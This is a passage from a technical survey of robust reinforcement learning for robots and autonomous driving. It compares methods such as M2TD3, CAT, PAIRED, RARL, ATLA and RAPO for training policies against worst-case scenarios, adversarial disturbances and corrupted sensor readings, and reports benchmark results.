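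A search that follows decreasing predicted return can stop at a local minimum and miss the worst case. For example, if a robot's load can be anything from 2 to 20 kg, the predicted return might rise from 40 at 2 kg to 90 at 8 kg, then fall to 10 at 20 kg. A search that starts at 5 kg moves to 2 kg and stays there. The policy then trains with light loads and remains weakest with heavy ones.

To reduce this risk, M2TD3 keeps five candidate scenarios and trains the policy against the one with the lowest predicted return. If a candidate comes too close to another or is seldom the worst, M2TD3 replaces it with a random one. On a pendulum with an uncertain pole mass, the worst-case return was 822 with five candidates and 577 with one. Without the rule for replacing candidates that are seldom the worst, it dropped to 541, so five candidates are of little use if most of them rarely affect training.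 The value function also has to be accurate across the whole scenario set, or the search will move towards the wrong scenarios. Training therefore begins with scenarios from the whole set and gradually concentrates on those near the candidates.

Tanabe and colleagues compared M2TD3 with domain randomization on 19 simulated tasks, each with one to three uncertain parameters, and trained every policy ten times. M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomization on 13 tasks and a lower average return on 13. For a four-legged robot with two uncertain parameters, M2TD3's worst-case return was 4,130, compared with 1,640 for domain randomization, and its average return was 5,440, compared with 6,320. Several other differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

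In two of the 19 tasks, which had deliberately narrow parameter ranges, domain randomization won even on the worst case, by 6,760 to 5,270 and by 3,420 to 2,880. When the range is narrow, the return hardly varies between scenarios, so raising the average also raises the worst case, and the average is easier to optimize. Searching for the worst case may therefore not be worthwhile for a designer who has already narrowed the ranges by measuring the robot.

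The tests also offer evidence on whether conditions should stay fixed during a run. A rival method, M3DDPG, assumes that the parameters can jump to their worst values at every step, but in these tests they stayed fixed within each run. Tanabe and colleagues' rule had a higher worst-case return than M3DDPG on 17 of the 19 tasks when both used the same underlying learning algorithm.

### Weighing harm against plausibility

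An engineer can measure the range of a load or a friction coefficient, but not the range of other drivers' behaviour. The most harmful manoeuvre another car can make is to swerve straight into the robot's path, but a driving policy learns very little from training against that. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore weights the harm of each manoeuvre by how likely a driver is to make it.

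CAT (closed-loop adversarial training) starts from nine-second traffic scenes that Waymo recorded on real roads. It keeps the first second and rewrites the path of one other car for the remaining eight. A forecasting network, trained on ordinary traffic, proposes 32 paths $Y_i$ and gives each a probability $P(Y_i)$. CAT also stores the driving policy's last five runs in the same scene, and checks each proposed path against each stored run for a collision. The score is

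$$\text{score}(Y_i)=P(Y_i)\sum_{j=1}^{5}P_j\,C_{ij},\qquad C_{ij}=\begin{cases}0.99^{k}&\text{if they first collide at step }k,\\0&\text{if they never collide,}\end{cases}$$

where $P_j$ is the weight of stored run $j$. Later collisions count for less because the forecast becomes less certain. CAT picks the path with the highest score, runs the policy against it, updates the policy, and stores the new run.

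Suppose the five stored runs have equal weight and three of the proposed paths are these:

| Path of the other car | Probability | Collisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.60 | none | 0 |
| Cuts in at close range | 0.10 | 3 of 5 runs, at step 40 | **0.040** |
| Swerves across two lanes | 0.01 | 5 of 5 runs, at step 20 | 0.008 |

CAT chooses the cut-in, whereas a search for collisions alone would choose the swerve. However, CAT's weighting only lowers the rank of an improbable path and does not rule it out. If the cut-in missed all five stored runs, CAT would choose the swerve, because the swerve's score of 0.008 would be higher than the cut-in's score of zero.

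CAT is fast enough to use during training. It needs 3.34 seconds per scene, while STRIVE, an earlier generator with a similar success rate, needs about 153. Over 10,000 training runs, that is nine hours against nearly 18 days. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 400 scenes in a simulator and tested them on 100 others:

| Trained on | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, CAT's traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic |
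|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.89% | 43.33% | 72.91% |
| Hand-written attacks | 15.61% | 30.31% | 62.42% |
| Attacks prepared before training | 17.15% | 36.96% | 68.89% |
| CAT | **13.43%** | **28.15%** | 72.47% |

The hand-written attacks made the policy safer but so timid that it completed much less of its route, a problem CAT avoided. Attacks prepared in advance helped less than attacks adapted to the current policy, although *Adv-BMT* (2025), a later paper on generating collision scenes, found only a slight benefit from adapting them. The results in the column for CAT's traffic are somewhat suspect because CAT generated both the training and the test attacks.

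In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) trained policies with several generators and tested each policy against the different generators. The policies tended to do best against their own generator. On attacks from hand-written rules, the CAT-trained policy crashed in 38.9% of runs, compared with 33.4% for one trained with SAGE, the paper's new generator. CAT's cars also often drove strangely, scoring 8.9 on a penalty for unnatural driving, compared with 1.4 for SAGE's most aggressive cars. SAGE partly fixes the gap in CAT's rule by treating leaving the road as disqualifying rather than as one more penalty to weigh. Its attacks on recorded driving succeed less often than CAT's, 76% of the time compared with 95%.

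A second successor, ADV-0, changes what counts as harm. CAT looks only for collisions, but a policy can also fail by stalling at a junction or driving off the road. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses the policy's whole return $J$:

$$P_{\text{adv}}(Y)\ \propto\ P(Y)\,\exp\!\big(-J(\pi,Y)/\tau\big).$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the choice favours harmful paths. Near zero, the rule always picks the worst path, and at high values it becomes domain randomization. Policies trained at either extreme did worse than those trained at a moderate temperature. At the low end, this is probably because constantly facing the worst case overwhelms a policy that is still learning. EPOpt's early instability points to the same problem, although the two methods are quite different.

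ADV-0 also retrains its traffic generator as the policy improves. Averaged over five kinds of test traffic and six learning algorithms, its policies crashed in 24.0% of runs, compared with 27.9% for CAT's policies and 32.0% for policies trained only on recorded traffic. Even on CAT's own scenes, ADV-0's policies crashed less often than CAT's (27.1% against 31.3%). Dangerous situations picked out of real traffic logs are better evidence than generated attacks, because no adversary designed them. In those situations, with other cars that react, the near-miss rate was 63% for ADV-0 and 83% for CAT.

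The third successor deals with collisions that no driver could avoid. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, point out that in such a scene the policy gets the same large penalty whatever it does, so it learns nothing about which action is better, except perhaps to drive timidly everywhere. Their method, AlignADV, tests generated scenes with a hand-written expert driver that knows in advance where every other car will go, then retrains the generator to produce more scenes that the expert survives. Out of roughly 15,000 scenes, the number that were unsolvable fell from 606 to 20, and the rest were about as dangerous as before. The expert mostly brakes or speeds up along its lane, so the method may well reject scenes where a skilful swerve would avoid the collision.

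AlignADV also predicts the current policy's chance of success in each scene and draws scenes in proportion to the predicted chance of failure. On a slightly different selection of Waymo scenes from CAT's, the results were:

| Trained with | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | 15.95% | 35.77% |
| Solvable scenes, drawn at random | 14.79% | 33.27% |
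| Solvable scenes, drawn by predicted failure | **11.80%** | **31.37%** |

It also reached a crash rate below 16% in 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT. In recorded traffic, most of the improvement came from the prediction. The gain from solvability alone was smaller than the variation between training runs, which is unsurprising because only 4% of the original scenes were unsolvable.

### Choosing by regret

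The expert driver in AlignADV answers a yes-or-no question: could anyone have survived this? An older idea is to ask how much better the policy could have done. Regret is the best return achievable in a scenario minus the return the policy earns there now. Suppose a delivery robot has three scenarios:

| Scenario | Best achievable return | Current return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded corridor | 100 | 70 | **30** |
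| Steep ramp | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Locked door | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot gets its lowest return in the locked-door scenario, so selecting scenarios by lowest return alone would keep training it there forever. Selecting by highest regret trains it in the corridor instead, where it has the most to learn.

The best achievable return is normally unknown. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) estimates it by training a second policy. In the paper's method, PAIRED, an adversary builds a scenario, and both policies run in it several times. The estimated regret is the second policy's best return minus the first policy's mean return. The adversary and the second policy learn to increase this number, and the first policy learns to reduce it. The adversary gains nothing by adding a locked door that neither policy can open. If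 the reward includes a bonus for speed, the adversary does best with the easiest task that the second policy can do and the first can't, so the tasks get harder step by step.

Dennis and colleagues prove that if every run is a clear success or a clear failure, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimizing the largest regret selects a policy that does so too. The worst-case objective lacks this property because one impossible scenario makes all policies tie, as the seized motors did in the delivery example at the start. They also prove that the first policy minimizes its largest regret if the three networks reach an equilibrium, where none can gain by changing alone (with the adversary and the second policy acting as a team), but training is not guaranteed to reach one.

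The main PAIRED experiment used mazes on a grid. After training on obstacle courses built by the adversary, the policies were tested on mazes designed by people. PAIRED's policies solved the Labyrinth maze in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Policies trained against a lowest-return adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and policies trained with domain randomization solved neither. In a test closer to robotics, the adversary applied torques to the joints of a simulated hopper. Once its torques could match the hopper's own, the lowest-return adversary held the reward at zero for the rest of training, whereas PAIRED's adversary left the task feasible.

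The accuracy of the estimate depends on how good the second policy is. If that policy earns 60 in the corridor and 18 on the ramp, the estimated regrets are −10 and 3, and the adversary chooses the ramp. Luck can also distort the estimate. In a scenario where any policy earns 100 one time in three and otherwise nothing, three typical runs have a best return of 100 and a mean of 33. The estimated regret is then 67, even though no policy can do better on average.

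Even a perfect estimate of regret may not measure what the designer cares about. If more training raises the corridor's return from 70 to 90 but lowers the ramp's from 15 to 8, the largest regret falls from 30 to 12, which counts as an improvement. But if a return of 8 means that the robot sometimes rolls off the ramp, the designer would have preferred the old policy.

### Comparing the four rules

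| Rule | What it needs | Main cost | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest returns in a batch (EPOpt) | A distribution over scenarios | Discards most runs | Stalls when all the kept runs fail alike |
| Search over parameters (M2TD3) | Continuous parameters that the program can set | A value function accurate over the whole set | Settles on a scenario that isn't the worst |
| Harm weighted by plausibility (CAT) | Recorded behaviour and a forecaster trained on it | A few seconds per scene | Picks an absurd or unavoidable collision when nothing else collides |
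| Regret (PAIRED) | A second policy and an adversary that builds scenarios | Trains three networks instead of one | Misjudges what is achievable |

The experiments use different simulated tasks, so their results can't be used to rank the four rules. The choice depends more on what the designer has to work with. For a few physical parameters with measured ranges, domain randomization is the first thing to try. EPOpt's selection is a small addition to it, training on all the samples first and then on only the worst tenth. M2TD3 makes more sense when the ranges are wide and the return varies a lot across them. Plausibility matters most when the scenario includes people, whose behaviour has no natural limit but has been recorded extensively.

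Regret takes the most computation of the four, but designers can often get part of its benefit with less. They can test whether a scenario is solvable by running an existing controller that has information the policy lacks, such as the true friction or the other cars' plans. AlignADV's expert driver is an example. If the controller succeeds, the scenario is solvable with that information, though not necessarily by a policy that relies on the robot's own sensors.

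## Training an adversary to choose the disturbances

Most of the selection rules above fix the conditions before a run begins. An adversary that acts during a run has to time its disturbances, so it learns its own policy alongside the robot's. This makes training difficult because each learner keeps changing the problem the other has to solve, and much of the research since 2017 addresses the resulting failures.

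### The game and its algorithm

Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) in 2017. At each step, the policy $\pi$ and the adversary $\nu$ both receive the robot's state. The policy chooses a motor command, the adversary chooses a force, and the simulator applies the two together. When the policy receives a reward of $r$, the adversary receives $-r$, so the two are playing a zero-sum game.

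Let $R(\pi,\nu)$ be the policy's expected return against a given adversary. As in PAIRED, the ideal result is an equilibrium, here a pair $(\pi^*,\nu^*)$ that satisfies

$$R(\pi,\nu^*)\ \le\ R(\pi^*,\nu^*)\ \le\ R(\pi^*,\nu)\qquad\text{for every }\pi\text{ and }\nu.$$

The right-hand inequality is the one that matters to a robot's designer. It means that no adversary within the budget can push the return of $\pi^*$ below $R(\pi^*,\nu^*)$. Exact methods for finding an equilibrium are far too slow for robots, so RARL trains the two networks in turns:

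```
start with a random policy π and a random adversary ν
repeat for a fixed number of rounds:
    repeat N_π times:              (ν stays frozen)
        run π against ν in the simulator, many times
        update π to raise the total of r
    repeat N_ν times:              (π stays frozen)
        run π against ν in the simulator, many times
        update ν to raise the total of −r
```

While one player trains, its opponent is frozen and acts as part of the environment, so each half of the loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and any standard algorithm can be used. The loop is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and existing convergence proofs cover simpler versions of the game.

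The limit on the adversary's force controls how much training focuses on bad runs, as $\alpha$ does in CVaR. A limit of zero gives ordinary training, as does $\alpha=1$. Raising the limit lets the adversary steer the robot into bad runs that would otherwise be rare, so the policy trains on lower and lower percentiles. The match is only qualitative, because no formula gives the force that corresponds to the worst tenth of runs. The force limit also has no natural maximum. It can keep rising until the robot can't do its task at all, whereas lowering $\alpha$ at most singles out the worst scenario in the set.

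The learned attacks make physical sense. When a cart stands still with its pole tilted, the adversary pushes the pole further over. When the cart is moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel. The cart then has to speed up to stay under the pole, which may carry it off the end of the track. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could recover by slowing down. Against a one-legged hopper, the adversary holds the foot back while it is in the air and lifts it while it is on the ground to reduce its grip.

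### Five simulated robots

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five standard tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator and chose by hand where the adversary's forces act. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points, both with RARL and with the same learning algorithm but no adversary. The last two columns give the return of the best policy when nothing disturbs it.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | RARL |
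|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (a cart balances a pole) | Centre of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | **5,444** |
| Swimmer (three links in a thick fluid) | Centre of the body | **358** | 354 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Foot | **3,614** | 3,590 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | Both feet | 5,418 | **5,854** |

The gains on HalfCheetah and Walker2d are 7% and 8%, and results on the other tasks are about equal. Surprisingly, training under attack helped even in undisturbed runs. Comparing the best of 50 policies is odd, though, because few designers train 50 and keep one. The mean over all 50 is more informative, and Pinto and colleagues found that RARL had a higher mean on all four of the harder tasks.

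They then changed the torso mass and friction coefficient, which had both been fixed during training. The ordinary policies lost much more of their return than RARL's. When mass and friction changed together, RARL's policies had the higher return in most combinations for both Hopper and HalfCheetah. RARL's policies also did better against a new adversary trained to attack them, but they had trained against the same kind of opponent, so the tests with changed physics are better evidence of robustness.

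These results all come from simulation and are nine years old. RARL has sometimes done worse as a baseline in later papers.

### False readings and altered commands

An adversary can also corrupt what the policy reads. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call this a state-adversarial Markov decision process. (They are not the group behind CAT.) The objective is

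$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi\big(\nu(s_t)\big),\quad \nu(s_t)\in B(s_t),$$

where $B(s)$ contains every reading the adversary may substitute for the true state $s$, for example all readings within $\varepsilon$ of it. The robot's true state $s_t$ still determines what happens next.

An ordinary decision process always has a deterministic policy at least as good as any random one, but this no longer holds when an adversary can falsify the policy's readings of the state. Suppose the right move is left in one state and right in another, and the adversary can make each state look like the other. A policy that always acts on its reading is then wrong in both states, while one that chooses left or right with equal probability is right half the time. There may also be no single policy that is best in every state, even among random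 ones.

Corrupting the readings during training so that the policy would adapt, an approach borrowed from image recognition, produced policies that had hardly learned their tasks. Ordinary training gave Hopper a return of 3,168. When the attack altered the readings on half of the training steps, the finished policy earned 174 without an attack, and when it altered them on every step, the policy earned 6. On a simulated humanoid, the return fell from 5,271 to 234 with half of the steps attacked and to 141 with all of them attacked.

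The remedy in the 2020 paper leaves the readings used to collect experience alone. It adds a penalty for the largest change in the motor command that any allowed false reading could cause:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\ \max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the average command the policy gives in state $s$, and $\Sigma$ describes how widely its commands scatter during training. With this penalty, the humanoid earned a reward of 6,624 when undisturbed and 6,074 under the strongest of five attacks, compared with 884 for the ordinary policy under attack.

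These attacks looked at most one step ahead or relied on an estimated value function. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, pointed out that finding the worst adversary for a frozen policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's action is the false reading and its reward is $-r$. A learned adversary was much stronger than the earlier attacks. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the best earlier attack cut the ordinary policy's return from 5,687 to 268, leaving the robot almost stationary, while the learned adversary cut it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards.

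Their training method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), uses RARL's loop with false readings in place of forces. The 2021 paper also gives the policy a memory. A single false reading can be impossible to detect, but it may not fit with the readings and commands of the previous second. For each method on Ant, the group trained 21 policies, attacked them all with hundreds of adversaries, and reported the policy of median robustness:

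| Policy on Ant | Return, no attack | Return, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | **5,687** | −872 |
| Smoothness penalty | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Learned adversary | 4,894 | 33 |
| Learned adversary, memory | 5,612 | 716 |
| Learned adversary, memory, smoothness penalty | 5,359 | **3,765** |

The learned adversary alone barely helped on Ant. Ant has 111 sensor readings, which give an attack many ways to exploit irregularities in the network, and the penalty directly reduces those irregularities. On Hopper and Walker2d, which have 11 and 17 readings, the learned adversary with memory did better than the penalty alone.

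The third option is to interfere with the commands on their way to the motors. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two versions. If $a$ is the policy's command and $\bar a$ the adversary's, the motors receive either

$$\begin{cases}a&\text{with probability }1-\alpha\\ \bar a&\text{with probability }\alpha\end{cases}\qquad\text{or}\qquad(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a .$$

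This $\alpha$ measures the adversary's share of control and is unrelated to CVaR. The first version resembles occasional violent shoves, and the second resembles a steady force such as extra weight. At $\alpha=0.1$, the second version turns a command of 0.8 into 0.62 if the adversary chooses −1. The designer sets only one number and needs no control over the simulator's physics, which is a practical advantage.

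Tessler and colleagues tuned both versions on Hopper, where the first version worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. With the same settings on other simulated robots, both versions beat ordinary training on most tasks, with and without disturbances. The second version was much more sensitive to its settings than the first.

In its 2026 tests, *RobustRLlib* found that the kind of change a method is meant to handle does not reliably predict where the method does well. The type of adversary that matches the expected disturbance is therefore not necessarily the best choice.

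### Policies that beat only their own adversary

RARL's loop can produce a policy that has learned the habits of one opponent. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, explain this with a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. With invented returns, the robot's choices might look like this:

| Robot's policy | North wind | South wind | Half the runs each |
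|---|---|---|---|
| Leans north | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Leans south | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Takes a wide stance | 60 | 60 | **60** |

If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot's best response is to lean north. It then gets a return of 100 in training, although a south wind, or perhaps no wind at all, would topple it. Randomizing the adversary's force at each step doesn't help much, because gusts that constantly change direction cancel out, so the robot gets little practice against a steady wind.

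Testing a policy against adversaries it did not train with can detect this. Vinitsky and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points, then ran each policy against the adversaries from the other runs. Policies trained against a single adversary did well against their own and very poorly against the rest. High returns at the end of adversarial training are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

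Their remedy is to train the policy against a population of adversaries. At the start of each run, the program picks one at random, and only that adversary learns from the run. If the policy starts to lean north, any adversary that blows from the south earns more reward and learns to do so more. The adversaries differ only because their networks start from different random numbers. The total amount of simulation is the same as with a single adversary. Policies trained against three adversaries held up under the swap test.

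The more important test used eight conditions that gave some body parts high friction and others low friction. The adversaries, which could add at most a quarter of the robot's maximum command to each motor, could not fully imitate these conditions. The figures are average returns over ten training runs.

| | Ordinary | Domain randomization | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
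| Hopper | 472 | **1,636** | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | **6,406** |
| Ant | 2,908 | **3,613** | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Using three adversaries instead of one helped a lot on Hopper and only slightly on the other tasks. Hopper's return peaked at three adversaries and generally declined as more were added, perhaps because each adversary had fewer runs to learn from. In separate tests with uniform changes in mass and friction, Hopper scored slightly lower with one adversary (1,094) than with none (1,182). This conflicts with RARL's results, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the reason is that the 2017 experiments used hand-picked points of attack.

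Domain randomization did better than the population of adversaries on two of the three robots, helped by training on the same ranges of mass and friction that supplied the extreme values in the tests. It did poorly on HalfCheetah because, with a friction range of 0.1 to 0.9, the policy learned to perform well at low friction but poorly at higher friction. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, it was the most robust method. A population is therefore useful because it gets fairly close to well-tuned randomization without anyone having to choose the ranges.

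### Going round in circles

The wind example also shows how the two learners can get stuck in a cycle. If the wind blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north. The adversary then switches to the south, the robot learns to lean south, and the adversary switches back. Each change improves the learner's result against the other's latest choice, but the robot never tries the wide stance because it is never the best reply to a single wind. Vinitsky and colleagues trace this observation to a 1964 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, in which players who keep choosing the best reply to each other cycle forever in a variant of rock-paper-scissors.

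A policy that loses to adversaries it used to beat is a sign of cycling. To detect this, the designer has to save old adversaries and periodically test the current policy against them, because the return against the current adversary rises and falls in healthy training too.

Continuing to train against old adversaries also fixes the problem. Suppose a share $p$ of runs has a north wind and the rest a south wind, and each update moves $p$ a tenth of the way towards whichever wind does more harm. Starting from $p=1$, the robot leans north and the share falls to 0.90, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59. Below 0.6, leaning north earns less than 60 on average, so the wide stance becomes the best reply. Once the robot adopts it, both winds do equal harm and the adversary gains nothing by switching. Larger steps could skip the range from 0.4 to 0.6, where the wide stance is the best reply.

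Tessler and colleagues use the same gradual blending in the theoretical form of their algorithm, though they blend the adversary's actions at each step instead of across runs. A population of adversaries has a similar effect, since the policy has to cope with all of them at once.

### Adversaries too strong to learn against

A policy can't learn from an adversary that can always make the robot fail, just as it can't learn from an unavoidable collision. The sign of this problem is a return that stays near its lowest possible value from early in training, as the hopper's did in the PAIRED experiments. Tessler and colleagues saw a milder case on InvertedPendulum, where their first version did worse than ordinary training. They suggest that $\alpha=0.1$, chosen on Hopper, gave the adversary too much control for balancing a pole.

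The simplest remedy is to lower the limit. A curriculum starts with a low limit and raises it as the policy improves, so the robot can learn its basic task first. For the cart with the 40 N motor, the limit might start at 5 N and rise to 20 N. The training program can also slow the adversary's learning. For the version in which the adversary replaces commands, Tessler and colleagues settled on ten policy updates for each adversary update. Giving the adversary more updates than the policy made the results worse, although according to their theory the order shouldn't matter for that version.

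All these settings need tuning for each robot. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) tries to avoid that by changing what the adversary maximizes. Its method, CoDRA, counts costs instead of rewards, so lower is better, and divides the total cost by the total squared force:

$$J=\frac{C}{D},\qquad C=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big],\qquad D=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\|d_t\|^2\Big].$$

The policy tries to lower this ratio and the adversary to raise it. Working with the logarithm of $J$ gives these update directions, where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the numbers inside the policy's and the adversary's networks:

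$$\text{policy: }-\frac{\nabla_\theta C}{C},\qquad\qquad \text{adversary: }\frac{\nabla_\phi C}{C}-\frac{\nabla_\phi D}{D}.$$

The policy is still updated in the same direction as before, though with a different step size, so the change matters only for the adversary. If the adversary pushes 10% harder throughout, the squared force rises by 21%, so the harder push helps it only if the cost rises by more than 21%. Once the pole has fallen and the cost can't get much worse, the adversary gains nothing from extra force.

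The idea resembles the disturber of Morimoto and Doya, which received a fixed penalty for each unit of squared force. Multiplying the adversary's direction by $C$ gives $\nabla_\phi C-(C/D)\nabla_\phi D$, so here the penalty is $C/D$, which changes automatically during training. With the unmodified ratio, an adversary could make $J$ enormous by hardly pushing, because $D$ would be nearly zero. In practice, CoDRA adds 1 to the size of each denominator in the update, which largely removes the incentive to stop pushing altogether.

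The experiments used two simulated carts, one balancing a single pole and the other a pole with a second pole hinged on top. Training for each method started from 20 random points. In the tests, a constant sideways force replaced the learned adversaries. On the double pole, a test force of 6 exceeded the adversary's training limit of 5.

| Constant force, double pole | Cost, CoDRA | Lowest cost among the six other methods |
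|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.08** | 0.91 (random forces) |
| 2 | **0.62** | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | **2.63** | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | **7.29** | 8.01 (RARL) |

CoDRA's protection fades quickly just beyond the training limit. At a force of 4, the pole fell in 8% of runs with CoDRA and in 54% to 100% with RARL, domain randomization, ordinary training and both of Tessler's versions. At a force of 6, it fell in 78% of runs with CoDRA and in 87% to 100% with the other five methods. CoDRA's cost at that force was also lower, but by barely more than the variation between training runs would explain.

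The policies were also tested with new masses that only domain randomization had used in training. CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations. In the ninth, with a light lower pole and a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, against 1.65 for Tessler's version with replaced commands. Averaged over all nine, CoDRA's lead over training with random forces was too small to distinguish from chance. Training with these forces, which were drawn afresh at every step without learning, was the strongest alternative to CoDRA in most conditions. Any future claim for a learned adversary should include a comparison with random forces.

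CoDRA had no advantage on the single pole. Its undisturbed cost was 1.91, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training and 0.59 for RARL, and it did worse than both at a force of 6. *Taming the Adversary* attributes this to the easier task, in which a fall doesn't end the run and an unrestrained adversary does little damage. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on two tasks that differ in several other ways. A constant force is also a fairly gentle test, because it isn't timed to do the most harm.

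### Policies that are too cautious

Training can also make a policy harder to deceive but too poor at its task to be useful. The sign is nominal performance far below that of an ordinary policy, often with little extra robustness. A heavy smoothness penalty, for example, can leave a policy hardly reacting to its sensors, which makes it hard to deceive but also bad at hopping. In the 2021 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the highest penalty weight cut Hopper's undisturbed return to 1,436, from 3,705 at a better setting, and its return under attack was still below that of the ATLA policy.

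One cause of excessive caution is the minimum in the worst-case objective, which ignores everything except the single worst outcome. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, replace it with a softer minimum. Their method, RAPO, trains on a collection of simulators with different physical parameters. The adversary chooses how much weight $w_k$ each simulator gets, but its budget $\kappa$ limits how far the weights may move from their original values $\rho_k$:

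$$\min_{w}\ \sum_k w_k h_k\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_k w_k\ln\frac{w_k}{\rho_k}\le\kappa ,$$

where $h_k$ is the value the policy can expect in simulator $k$. The sum on the right is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The solution is

$$w_k\ \propto\ \rho_k\,e^{-\beta h_k},$$

with $\beta$ just large enough to use up the budget.

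Suppose four simulators start with equal weights and the policy's expected values in them are 100, 90, 80 and 30. With a budget of 0.175, $\beta$ is about 0.02 and the weights become 13%, 16%, 19% and 52%. The weighted mean is 58, between the plain average of 75 and the minimum of 30. Putting all the weight on the worst simulator would require a budget of $\ln 4$, or 1.39.

CVaR also softens the minimum, but it limits how much each scenario's weight can grow, whereas this budget limits the total change in the weights. The exponential weights also never reach zero, so the policy keeps training on the easy simulators.

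RAPO applies the same idea a second time, at every step of a run. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates its value estimates using the average value of the next state. RAPO samples several possible next states from the collection of simulators and uses the lowest average that an adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ could produce by reweighting them. Searching through all possible reweightings would be slow, but a standard result in optimization, known as duality, turns the problem into a search for one number, $\eta$:

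$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}[V]=\max_{\eta\ge 0}\left\{-\frac1\eta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\eta V}\big]-\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}\right\}.$$

Here $V$ is the value of the next state, $\hat p$ gives the original probabilities, and $p$ ranges over all probabilities within the budget. With next-state values of 100, 90, 80 and 30 and $\varepsilon=0.175$, the best $\eta$ is about 0.02 and the result is again 58.

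For small budgets there is a simple approximation. Expanding the logarithm gives roughly $\bar V-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\sigma^2-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{\eta}$, where $\bar V$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the next-state values. This is largest at $\eta=\sqrt{2\varepsilon}/\sigma$, where it equals

$$\bar V-\sigma\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

In the example, that is $75-26.9\times0.59$, or about 59. The policy is therefore most pessimistic where the simulators' predictions of what happens next differ most, with little pessimism where they match. Because of the square root, quadrupling the budget only doubles the pessimism.

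The right $\eta$ differs for each state and action, so a small network learns to predict it, and a short search adjusts the prediction to fit the budget. Kim and Sreenath call this network an adversary, although it doesn't act on the robot and only lowers the value estimates from which the policy learns. This avoids some of the problems with RARL's loop, because no opponent can overpower the robot.

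However, the budget excludes any outcome that no simulator in the collection produces, because giving that outcome any weight would make the divergence infinite. If RAPO does well outside its training range, it must be because behavior learned at the hard end of the range happens to carry over.

For Walker2d, the training simulators covered 80% to 120% of the normal mass, inertia, friction and motor torque, and the tests varied one of these at a time from 50% to 150%. Inside the training range, RAPO closely matched ordinary training. Outside it, RAPO's return fell only modestly, while the ordinary policy's return collapsed. Domain randomization delayed the decline but did not prevent it, RARL was unstable, and EPOpt was overly cautious. Each result comes from five training runs. Removing either the reweighted simulators or the learned $\eta$ made the policy less robust, and removing both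 gave the steepest decline.

In the second, harder task, a simulated quadrotor had to move a weight, hanging from a flexible cable, along a looping path. In training, the weight was at most 0.25 kg and the cable at most 0.5 metres long. In the test, the weight was 0.5 kg, the cable was 1 metre long, and the random forces and torques had twice their earlier range.

| Method | Error in training conditions | Error in the harder test | Crashes in the harder test |
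|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | **7.5 cm** | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | **9.4 cm** | **0%** |

RAPO lost almost no performance in training conditions and had by far the smallest error at double the training limits. Its real lead may be larger, because the errors exclude runs that crashed, which were the other methods' worst. RAPO's zero crash rate is less certain, because Kim and Sreenath base the crash rates on 20 runs, and a policy that crashed one time in ten would still complete all 20 without a crash about 12% of the time. RARL crashed twice as often as domain randomization here, so training an adversary doesn't by itself beat random variation.

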